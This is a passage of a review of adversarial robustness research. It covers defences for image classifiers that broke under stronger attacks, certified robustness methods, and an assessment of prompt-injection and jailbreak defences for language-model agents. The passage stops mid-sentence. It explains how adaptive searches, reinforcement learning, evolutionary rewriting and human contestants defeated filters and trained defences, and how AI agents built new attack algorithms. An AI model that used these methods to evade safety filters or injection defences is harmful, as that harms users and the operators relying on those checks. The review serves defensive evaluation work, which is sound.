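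Reported results often show signs that a test was weak. The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of almost 40% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by half the brightness range. Changes that large can turn every picture the same shade of grey, which would leave the classifier guessing among ten categories and scoring about 10%. The attack was clearly missing changes that would have lowered the accuracy further.

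### One claim corrected: 80% to 30%

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the brightness x is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising x to 0.67 doesn't change any digits. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives ordinary projected gradient descent no direction in which to change x.

The developers of thermometer encoding wrote their own white-box attack for the encoded inputs. Under this attack, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy, and one also trained against the attack kept 80%. But the second network's accuracy fell to 67% on images made to fool a different network. An attacker with full access to the network could use those same images, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

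Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's answer. When computing the gradient, they replaced each digit with a smooth approximation:

g(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Here l is the number of levels. For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the first digit becomes 0.56 and the sixth 0.06. Both rise steadily with x, so the gradient now shows which way to move each pixel. The gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough over many steps.

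Under the stronger attack, accuracy with the encoding fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training without the encoding, kept 47% accuracy. Adding the encoding therefore lowered accuracy by 17 points, rather than raising it by 33 as it had appeared to, because the network with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack.

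If the reported 80% had been real, it would still top the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the best score is 73.71%. A trend drawn from Mądry and colleagues' result in June 2017 to this one in early 2018 would have implied that the error rate under attack halves about every six months, but on the leaderboard it has taken about six years to halve.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same for language models. They tested twelve defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a check that is supposedly hidden from the attacker. The defences had been public for about three to twenty months.

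Every attack used the same loop: propose some text, score the result, keep the best attempts and try again. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- following gradients, which they found unreliable for text and used on only one defence;
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model is trained on its own successes;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts;
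- human attackers.

The papers introducing most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of these defences, the new attacks succeeded in more than 90% of scenarios. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

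The clearest comparison uses 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated messages, travel bookings and office work. All rates in the table are per scenario. The static test used one fixed template, while the adaptive search could make up to 800 attempts. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
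|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
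| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Part of the gap arises because the static attacker had only one try. But successful searches did not usually take many attempts, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence. PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

Nasr and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and defence, including models with no added defence. The static attack never succeeded against twelve of these, but adaptive search succeeded against the same twelve in 47% to 89% of scenarios, with a median of 71%. Where the static attack's success rate was 15% or more, the adaptive rate was at least 82%. A static test therefore gives some indication of which systems are weaker, but very little of how often a determined attacker will succeed.

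More than 500 people took part in the human test, an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for the agent to come across, watched what it did and revised their attempts. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people as a group succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many contestants could attempt each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

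In a task protected by MELON, 0.4% of submissions hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, compared with 11.1% without the defence. MELON may have made each attempt much less likely to work, though contestants' skill and effort varied too much to be sure. Together, contestants still hijacked agents protected by MELON 69 times.

### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could carry out such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level.

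The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as exercises for a course. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat 11 of the 51 research defences (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, beating 18 of the 24 (75%). Finding the weakness was often easier than getting the code to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the research defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. No model beat any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library.

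The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. These results date from March 2025, and later models are much better at programming, so 21% is probably a minimum for what AI can do now. The evidence on 2026 models comes from related tests.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms for language models. Each agent started with more than 30 published methods, wrote a variant, tested it and repeated this without human help. The best result came from a method by Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in all test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the agents' best method succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

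The agents made most of this progress by combining and tuning known techniques, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. The attacks required full access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial agents do not have. In the Meta-SecAlign test, the attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, which is much easier than getting an agent to complete a harmful task.

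*AutoDojo* (2026) automatically attacks agents without that access. It tested ten defences against prompt injection on five models and found that static benchmarks often overstated how well defences worked. Agents have also become good at attacking ordinary software. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 software flaws into working attacks and GPT-5.5 turned 120, with a two-hour limit and standard protections switched off. With the protections on, the success rate fell greatly but not to zero.

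Automation should shorten the time between a defence's publication and its first break. Developers can run the same tools before they publish, which could make their claims more accurate. But the 2020 results are a reason for caution, because nearly all of those developers had run adaptive attacks and still overestimated their defences.

### Selection effects and survivors

The failure rate depends heavily on how researchers chose the defences. All ten detectors and all thirteen of the 2020 defences failed, and all twelve defences for language models failed largely or completely. In Croce and Hein's broader sample, only nine of 25 models lost more than ten points.

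Researchers rarely get credit for breaking a single defence, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so published attacks tend to cover several defences at once and reveal a new kind of failure. A team that tries to break a defence and fails has little to publish. Tramèr and colleagues did report on every defence they had selected, but they picked one example of each idea and skipped others they expected to fail similarly. Croce and Hein, by contrast, included many versions of adversarial training, so a single successful idea counts several times in their total.

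Both evaluations also left out some defences that would probably have done well. Athalye and colleagues excluded two that came with proofs of robustness. Nasr and colleagues excluded designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted content, because the attacks could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. They noted that such designs suit only some tasks.

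Most defences have probably never been independently tested. When Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark, they found 211 distinct adversarial-example defences with public code, and just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. The failure rate among the rest is unknown. It could be higher than among the re-tested defences, because those mostly came from papers accepted at leading conferences.

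Adversarial training has held up best. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues reported for their network in 2017 by less than two percentage points. The most robust models in Croce and Hein's test all used variants of adversarial training. Weak training attacks are a problem for language models too. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones.

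*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the method's remaining weaknesses. It becomes expensive for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not protect against types of attack missing from the training. The billion-weight ImageNet classifier of 2024 shows that spending more can partly solve the first problem. The last weakness matters most for agents, because planted instructions come in far more forms than small pixel changes do.

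### A discount for new claims

In Croce and Hein's group of 25 models, the average loss was 11.5 points, but few models lost close to that amount. The sixteen that held up lost 3 points on average, and the other nine lost 27. Asking which group a new defence belongs to is therefore more useful than subtracting 11 points from every claim.

Two warning signs would have identified most of the nine. The first was an unusually high claimed score. Of the five highest published scores, four fell by 24 to 40 points under stronger attacks, and the top two, 68.7% and 66.9%, ended up below Mądry and colleagues' network. Only the 62.5% claim held up, and it became the 2019 record. This pattern is unsurprising when developers test their own defences, because a high score can result from either a strong defence or a weak test.

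The other warning sign was high accuracy on unaltered images, which robust training normally reduces. Nine of the 25 models scored above 89% on such images, and eight of those collapsed under stronger attacks. The ninth was trained on extra photographs. These patterns come from one small sample, and a real breakthrough would also show both signs.

For classifiers, a reasonable rule is to subtract about three points from the score of a model that uses well-tested adversarial training. A defence based on a new mechanism should be treated as no better than adversarial training until outsiders have attacked it.

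Published results for agents need a much larger discount. Judging by the AgentDojo results, a defence with a 0% attack success rate in a static test could have a rate anywhere from 47% to 89% per scenario against an adaptive attacker. Those figures come from 2025 models, so the range may have shifted, but static results should not be used to calculate a halving time. Attackers have also had the least time to break the newest defences, so the latest part of any trend looks better than it is.

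A recent example is *APEX* (2026), a defence for agents. In October, its developers reported that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks and that agents still completed most of their ordinary tasks. They also tried AutoDojo's attacks on AgentDojo, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but left this test out of their reported results because the attacks did little better than the original static ones. They said that a proper test would need stronger attacks. APEX may be as strong as the reported results suggest, but so far only its own developers have reported them.

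## How far guaranteed robustness has come

A certificate guarantees that no change to a particular image within a stated limit will alter a classifier's answer. Better attacks have lowered many measured scores, but they can lower a certified score only if the proof or the software behind it contains a mistake. Certified accuracy is therefore the safest of the three records to extrapolate from, although it covers the narrowest range of attacks.

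### What a certificate proves

A certified answer is stable but not necessarily right. As Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate that it will stay wrong for every similar image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers.

The guarantee covers only changes within the budget, and certificates use two kinds of budget. One limits the change to each pixel value, for example to 8/255, as on the leaderboard. The other limits the total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. On an ImageNet photograph, a distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps or 1,000 values by 8. The per-value limit allows small changes to every value but rules out large ones, so scores under the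 two limits are not directly comparable.

Software that certifies robustness can also have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one widely used certifier uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the software certified a digit classifier on 98.42% of test images at a distance of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Some certifiers also estimate a network's sensitivity with a calculation that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the sensitivity and overstates the guarantee.

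For common types of network, checking exactly whether any allowed change to the input alters the answer is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the network's size. Most methods compute a cautious bound instead. If the bound rules out a change of answer, they issue a certificate. Otherwise they issue no certificate, even though the answer may be safe.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes the range of values that each part of a network could take as an attacker changes the image within allowed limits. If these ranges guarantee that the correct category scores highest, no allowed change can cause a misclassification.

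The simplest version, interval bound propagation, stores only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Suppose a pixel value x is between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes 2x, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, and another computes x + 0.3, which ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. A third neuron subtracts the second result from the first. Going by the ranges alone, its value could be as low as 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 or as high as 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. If the classifier answers "cat" only when this value is positive, interval bounds cannot certify the answer.

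In fact, 2x − (x + 0.3) equals x − 0.3, which is always between 0.1 and 0.3, so the answer is "cat" for every allowed x. The intervals don't show this because each neuron's interval is computed separately, even though both neurons depend on the same pixel. The resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept track of more of these relationships. Their networks use a common type of neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the input ẑ is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the output z follows a straight line. If ẑ can range from a negative value ℓ to a positive value u, they replace the bent line with the triangle that encloses it:

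z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  (u − ℓ) · z ≤ u · (ẑ − ℓ)

The rest of the network is linear, so finding the correct category's smallest possible lead becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Solving one for every image and category would still be too slow, so Wong and Kolter computed a guaranteed lower bound on the solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. This was fast enough to use during training, so the network could learn to be easier to certify. On handwritten digits, they guaranteed an error rate below 5.8% against changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel value.

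*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to CIFAR-10. It raised the best certified accuracy from 20% to 63.6% with a budget of 2/255 per value, and reached 29.1% at the leaderboard's budget of 8/255. These scores came from a cascade of networks, in which each network handles the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade labelled only 64.1% of unaltered images correctly at the smaller budget and 29.2% at the larger. Training for certification had pushed many of the networks' weights to zero, so much of their capacity went unused.

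Later that year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that the cruder interval method could beat more sophisticated ones. Intervals give loose bounds for most networks, but training a network with them can make the bounds tight. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of such training methods, a thorough check of one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255 certified 55.99% of images, and attacks left 56.10% correctly classified. The proofs captured almost all of the network's robustness, but it labelled only 67.49% of unaltered images correctly.

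Progress at larger perturbation budgets has nearly stopped. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) carefully re-tuned old and new interval methods. At 8/255, the 2018 method was still among the best for some trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and gains since then had been marginal. At 2/255, the newer methods did better than their developers had reported.

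Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings, and that performance was worse in every comparison when separate images were used instead. Certified accuracy can therefore be overstated even if every certificate is valid.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can be applied to any classifier because it does not depend on what happens inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the size of the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

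R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the distance within which the leading category cannot change, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The leading category wins at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up wins at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

When σ is 0.5, the leading category might receive 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up 10%. Φ⁻¹ of these shares is 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. With shares of 99% and 1%, R would be 1.16.

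The proof uses the least robust classifier that could have produced these votes, so its guarantee holds for any classifier with the same votes. That worst-case classifier has a flat boundary between the two categories, at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image by 0.64 shifts the cloud of noisy copies 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 standard deviations towards the boundary, just enough to reduce the leader's share from 90% to 50%.

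Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so researchers estimate p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues typically used 100,000 copies and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The sample size limits how large a guarantee can be. With σ at 0.5, even if all the copies agree, the largest certifiable distance is 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.9 with 100,000.

The classifier also has to work well on noisy images, which at first required special training. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoided that training with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. The system adds noise, removes it with the diffusion model in one step and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Both models were publicly available, and the ImageNet system needed no further training.

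At a distance of 0.5, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 57% to 71.1%. Removing the noise over many steps, as image generators usually do, made the classifier less accurate, perhaps because each step loses some information about the original picture. The method did worse at larger distances. At 3.0, it certified 13.1% of images, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

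A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change for each unit of change in its input. If L is known, the difference between the two highest scores, s₁ and s₂, gives a certificate immediately:

R = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L)

If L is 1 and the scores are 3.0 and 2.3, R is 0.7/1.41, or 0.50. The classifier runs only once, and the guarantee is a proof with no sampling error.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on L, but for an ordinary network this limit is usually far too high to be useful. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer's constant exceeds 1, and train them to give the correct category a large lead. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified distance of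 about 0.24.

Until recently, most of these networks had at most 32 million weights, and performance quickly levelled off as they grew. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to two billion. Its layers rotate the data without stretching it, and a modified training procedure preserves this property at each update. Simple shifts, which also avoid stretching the data, move information between neighbouring parts of the image. On ImageNet at a distance of 1.0, LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Smoothing had already reached 54.3% at that distance in 2022, but with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

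### The record from 2018 to 2026

The table shows how certified accuracy has developed at fixed budgets. "Ordinary accuracy" is the same system's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Images and budget | Published | Method | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | 2018 | Bound propagation | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 2018 | Bound propagation | 29.1% | 29.2% |
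| CIFAR-10, distance 36/255 | 2021 | Lipschitz-bounded | 62.6% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 36/255 | 2023 | Lipschitz-bounded | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 36/255 | 2025 | Lipschitz-bounded, synthetic images | 78.3% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 36/255 | 2026 | Lipschitz-bounded, synthetic images | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 2019 | Smoothing | 43.0% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 2019 | Smoothing, adversarial training, extra data | 63.4% | 80.1% |
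| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 2022 | Smoothing, diffusion model | 65.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, distance 0.5 | 2019 | Smoothing | 49.0% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, distance 0.5 | 2020 | Smoothing, improved training | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet, distance 0.5 | 2022 | Smoothing, diffusion model | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, distance 1.0 | 2019 | Smoothing | 37.0% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, distance 1.0 | 2022 | Smoothing, diffusion model | 54.3% | 77.1% |
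| ImageNet, distance 1.0 | 2026 | Lipschitz-bounded | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The 2019 and 2022 smoothing scores on ImageNet come from samples of only 500 and 1,000 images, so a difference of a point or two means little. Current smoothing scores are probably higher than those from 2022. More recent methods, such as the one in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), still rely on diffusion models.

Certified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. For smoothing on ImageNet, it fell between February 2019 and June 2022 at a rate that would halve it about every four years at a distance of 0.5 and every seven years at 1.0. For Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 36/255, the rate since 2021 would halve it about every five years. These halving times are similar to the 6.2 years for measured robust error on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

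As on the leaderboard, most of the progress came in a few large jumps. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, smoothing gained 20 points during 2019 and then two over the next three years. At that slower pace, the error rate would take about 35 years to halve. The later jump on ImageNet came from combining a better classifier with a diffusion model, both of which other researchers had developed for other purposes.

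Synthetic training images also helped. The 2026 CIFAR-10 score at 36/255 was 81.7% with them and 73.2% without them, though the higher-scoring network was also twice as large. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again. Larger networks bring similarly modest gains. In Hu and colleagues' tests on 400 ImageNet categories, making the network four times as wide, with about sixteen times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

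The clearest comparison between certified and measured robustness is on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In May 2018, Wong and colleagues reported 29% certified accuracy, while the best accuracy under attack was 47%, a gap of 18 points. The leaderboard record for accuracy under attack is now 73.7%, so certified accuracy would have to be about 56% to keep the gap from widening. Gowal and colleagues raised the certified score later in 2018, but Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal gains after that. Even if certified accuracy had risen ten points since May 2018, the gap would now be about 35 points.

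That gap may exist because the most robust networks resist many attacks that current methods cannot rule out by proof, or because they still have weaknesses that no attack has found. The *CTBENCH* result shows that proofs can come very close to measured robustness, but only for a network trained to make proofs easy, which the leaderboard's best networks were not.

### Why smoothing struggles with per-pixel budgets

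Smoothing certifies a total distance, which translates into a much smaller budget for each value. If every one of n values changes by t, the total distance is t·√n, so a certified distance R covers a change of up to R/√n in every value.

When a change is spread evenly over an image, the change to each value is the total distance divided by the square root of the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a distance of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3 brightness steps per value, compared with the leaderboard's 8. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, it allows only about a third of a step, compared with the leaderboard's 4. The 71.1% on ImageNet is therefore a guarantee against evenly spread changes about a twelfth as large as the leaderboard allows.

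Cohen and colleagues showed that, if only the vote shares are known, no proof can guarantee robustness beyond the distance R for smoothing with bell-curve noise. Covering the leaderboard's ImageNet budget would require an R of 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed, σ would have to be about 1.6, which is larger than the brightness range from 0 to 1. Few classifiers could recognize anything in images that noisy.

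Larger images offset part of this problem. At a higher resolution, neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so the same scene stays recognizable under stronger noise and σ can be larger. On CIFAR-10, covering 8/255 requires a distance of 1.74, but none of the methods that Carlini and colleagues compared certified more than 40% of images even at 1.0.

### The cost in accuracy and time

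Certified systems are usually less accurate than uncertified ones on unaltered images, but for smoothing this gap has shrunk. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate on its own and 82.8% accurate in the smoothed system tuned for a distance of 0.5. For a distance of 2.0, which needs more noise, accuracy fell to 60.0%. Lipschitz-bounded networks lose more accuracy. The best ImageNet version is 57.0% accurate when trained for a distance of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for 1.0.

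Training for certification can also make a network less resistant to actual attacks. In experiments with a perturbation size of 8/255, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that tuning networks for tighter interval bounds could greatly lower their accuracy under attack, while tuning the same methods to resist attacks could raise it. Developers may therefore have to choose between a network that is easier to certify and one that is harder to fool.

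Running time differs even more between methods. A Lipschitz-bounded network runs once per image. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies a second, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies would take about two minutes on one chip. Their ImageNet system took 1.5 seconds per copy, or roughly four hours for the 10,000 copies they used per image. For bound propagation, Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds of exact checking per image, and checking the best networks from a single training method took 1,311 hours.

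A smoothed classifier is much faster when it gives an answer without a certificate. The 2019 ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of an image, but it gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause more of these refusals by changing an image so that the top two categories nearly tie, even if the change is within the certified distance. An agent with this defence might avoid the wrong action but still fail to finish its task.

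### Certificates against patches

An attacker who buys an advertisement or uploads a product photo controls one region of a page and can change it completely. The budgets above do not cover this attacker. Turning a 300-by-250-pixel advertisement from black to white changes it by 474 in total distance, whereas the largest distance certified for ImageNet is around 3.

A patch certificate covers attacks that change a limited area of a picture by any amount. Such a certificate can come from counting votes. Suppose a classifier divides a picture into 100 vertical strips, makes a separate guess from each and returns the most common answer. A patch that touches at most 15 strips can move at most 15 votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by at most 30. If "cat" has 70 votes and "dog" has 30, the lead is 40, so the answer stays "cat" whatever the patch shows. If the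 vote is 60 to 40, the lead is only 20, so there is no guarantee.

This type of certificate fits a web page better because it makes no assumption about what the patch contains, such as a faint pattern or a written instruction. But on a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide, a 300-pixel advertisement could touch 25 of the 100 strips, so an answer would need more than 75 votes to be safe. Each strip also has to contain enough information for a good guess, which is hard when the meaning depends on text that runs across the page.

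The more basic problem for an agent is that the right action often depends on a small part of the screen. A price, a date or a "Cancel" button usually takes up less space than an advertisement. If a patch certificate guarantees that nothing in an advertisement-sized region can change the agent's choice, the agent cannot respond to those details either. Patch certificates are therefore more useful for broad judgements, such as whether a page is a checkout form, than for deciding where to click.

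### Language and vision-language models

Extending certificates to the models behind agents is difficult, partly because most of these models are transformers. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to decide how strongly each part of the input affects the others. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so it has no Lipschitz constant, meaning there is no limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. Researchers have replaced it with alternatives that are easier to bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of image classifiers without attention.

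These models also produce sentences or actions, so a certificate needs a definition of what counts as the same answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second classifier to sort the outputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Smoothing can then guarantee that the category, though not the wording, stays the same within a certified distance of the input. The guarantee holds only if the second classifier's error rate is below a known limit.

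Other certificates cover only part of a system. Jain and colleagues describe a faster form of smoothing that certifies, again for small changes, the part of a vision-language model that turns images into numbers. They think it is still difficult to certify a whole model, including how it combines text with images and follows instructions. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) deals with attackers who make different kinds of changes at once.

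For text, the budget can be a number of edits. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method that guarantees a text classifier's answer won't change under a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements. An edit budget fits prompt injection better than a pixel budget does, because an attacker who plants an instruction is inserting text. But a 20-word instruction takes at least 20 insertions, even if a whole word counts as one edit. A certificate for one or two edits protects against misspellings and swapped words but not a planted sentence.

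None of these certificates guarantees that an agent will ignore a readable instruction on a page. A designer can get a different kind of guarantee, even if the model is not robust, by restricting what the agent can do.

Smoothing a whole agent would also take a lot of computation, since each step of a task involves a new screenshot. A 50-step task would need 50 runs of the model without smoothing, and five million with 100,000 noisy copies per step. Seferis and colleagues calculate that a hundredth to a thousandth as many copies can be enough with little loss, which would reduce the total to between 5,000 and 50,000 runs.

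## Does the record of image classifiers apply to agents?

The part of an agent that processes images has the same weakness as an image classifier, and attackers can exploit it with the same mathematics. The classifier record is therefore a close guide to attacks that alter pixels. It is less informative about planted instructions, which an agent reads correctly and then follows.

### Why language models may be harder to secure

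*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on large language models (LLMs) are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. Researchers studying classifiers had a clear goal, a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change an image, and a simple score, yet a decade of work has not made classifiers robust to small pixel changes. Rando and colleagues fear that the next decade of work, on LLMs and without those advantages, will achieve little.

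A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but a language model usually fails by producing something harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Attackers also have no set limit on the text they can use, because any text that draws out forbidden content counts as an attack. In some studies they may even retrain the model. Without a common limit on attacks, researchers cannot rank defences the way RobustBench ranks classifiers.

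The problem is harder to solve partly because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss rises, but can't change a word in such small steps. Automated searches therefore work less well on text, and skilled people often find better attacks. Defense is harder too, because adversarial training requires a strong automated attack, and a certificate requires a defined limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Developers of language models instead train on known attacks, add filters or alter inputs at random, but nobody can calculate how much security these methods provide.

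In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues measured how weak text attacks were at the time. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce an unlikely word. They then tested two automated attacks on the same problems, all of which had at least one known solution. The better attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as much text. A language model can therefore look robust just because the attack on it was weak. Automated attacks have improved since, but people as a group still beat the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest.

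Evaluation is harder than it was for image classifiers because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless, and attackers can also fool the judge. A defence with a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both make the same mistakes. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so outsiders may not be able to repeat a test.

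### Prompt injection as a test case

Prompt injection has most of these problems, although success is often easier to define. A program can check whether an agent emailed the attacker, so nobody has to decide how harmful a reply was. But a realistic test needs an environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, so many researchers settle for a simulation scored by a language model.

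The attacker can write anything, put it anywhere the agent looks, and steer the agent gradually over several turns. Rando and colleagues conclude that even a simplified standard problem, comparable to the 8/255 budget, would be hard to design. But attackers often cannot see the agent's intermediate steps, which makes it hard to refine an attack, and most rely on handwritten instructions.

Rando and colleagues also mention a shortage of open models that work well as agents, which makes results hard to reproduce. That shortage has eased. Two studies from autumn 2026 attacked eleven open models running as agents.

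### Four opposing views

Rando and colleagues discuss four views that conflict with their own. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped simplifying them. Small pixel changes were always a stand-in for real threats. Researchers could set similar limits for text, such as a maximum number of changed words, but most have chosen to study attackers without limits. This may explain why progress looks slow, but it doesn't make agents safer, because real attackers have no limits either.

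Some researchers think language models are easier to defend than classifiers because certain outputs are never acceptable. A classifier must recognize guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it, whereas a chatbot can always refuse to explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that attackers can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. The argument is even weaker for agents, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. An agent should send a file or pay a bill if its user asks, but not if an attacker does.

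Companies increasingly rely on layers of safeguards, which might reduce the risk enough even if the model remains easy to fool. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have protected users, but warn that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and secret. The argument for layers is especially strong for agents, because their actions pass through software that can block them. RobustBench tests classifiers alone, so its scores don't measure how much the layers would help.

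The last view is that newer models are measurably harder to attack. In support, hijack rates on leading agents have fallen fast in developers' own tests. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist average attacks better, but think resistance to the worst attacks has "barely improved". Only tests with adaptive attackers can show whether the worst case has improved.

### Steering a model through an image

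Rando and colleagues recommend working on well-defined parts of the problem. Attacks through images are one such part, because the attacker can again have a budget and follow a gradient. To make a vision-language model produce a chosen text, the attacker looks for

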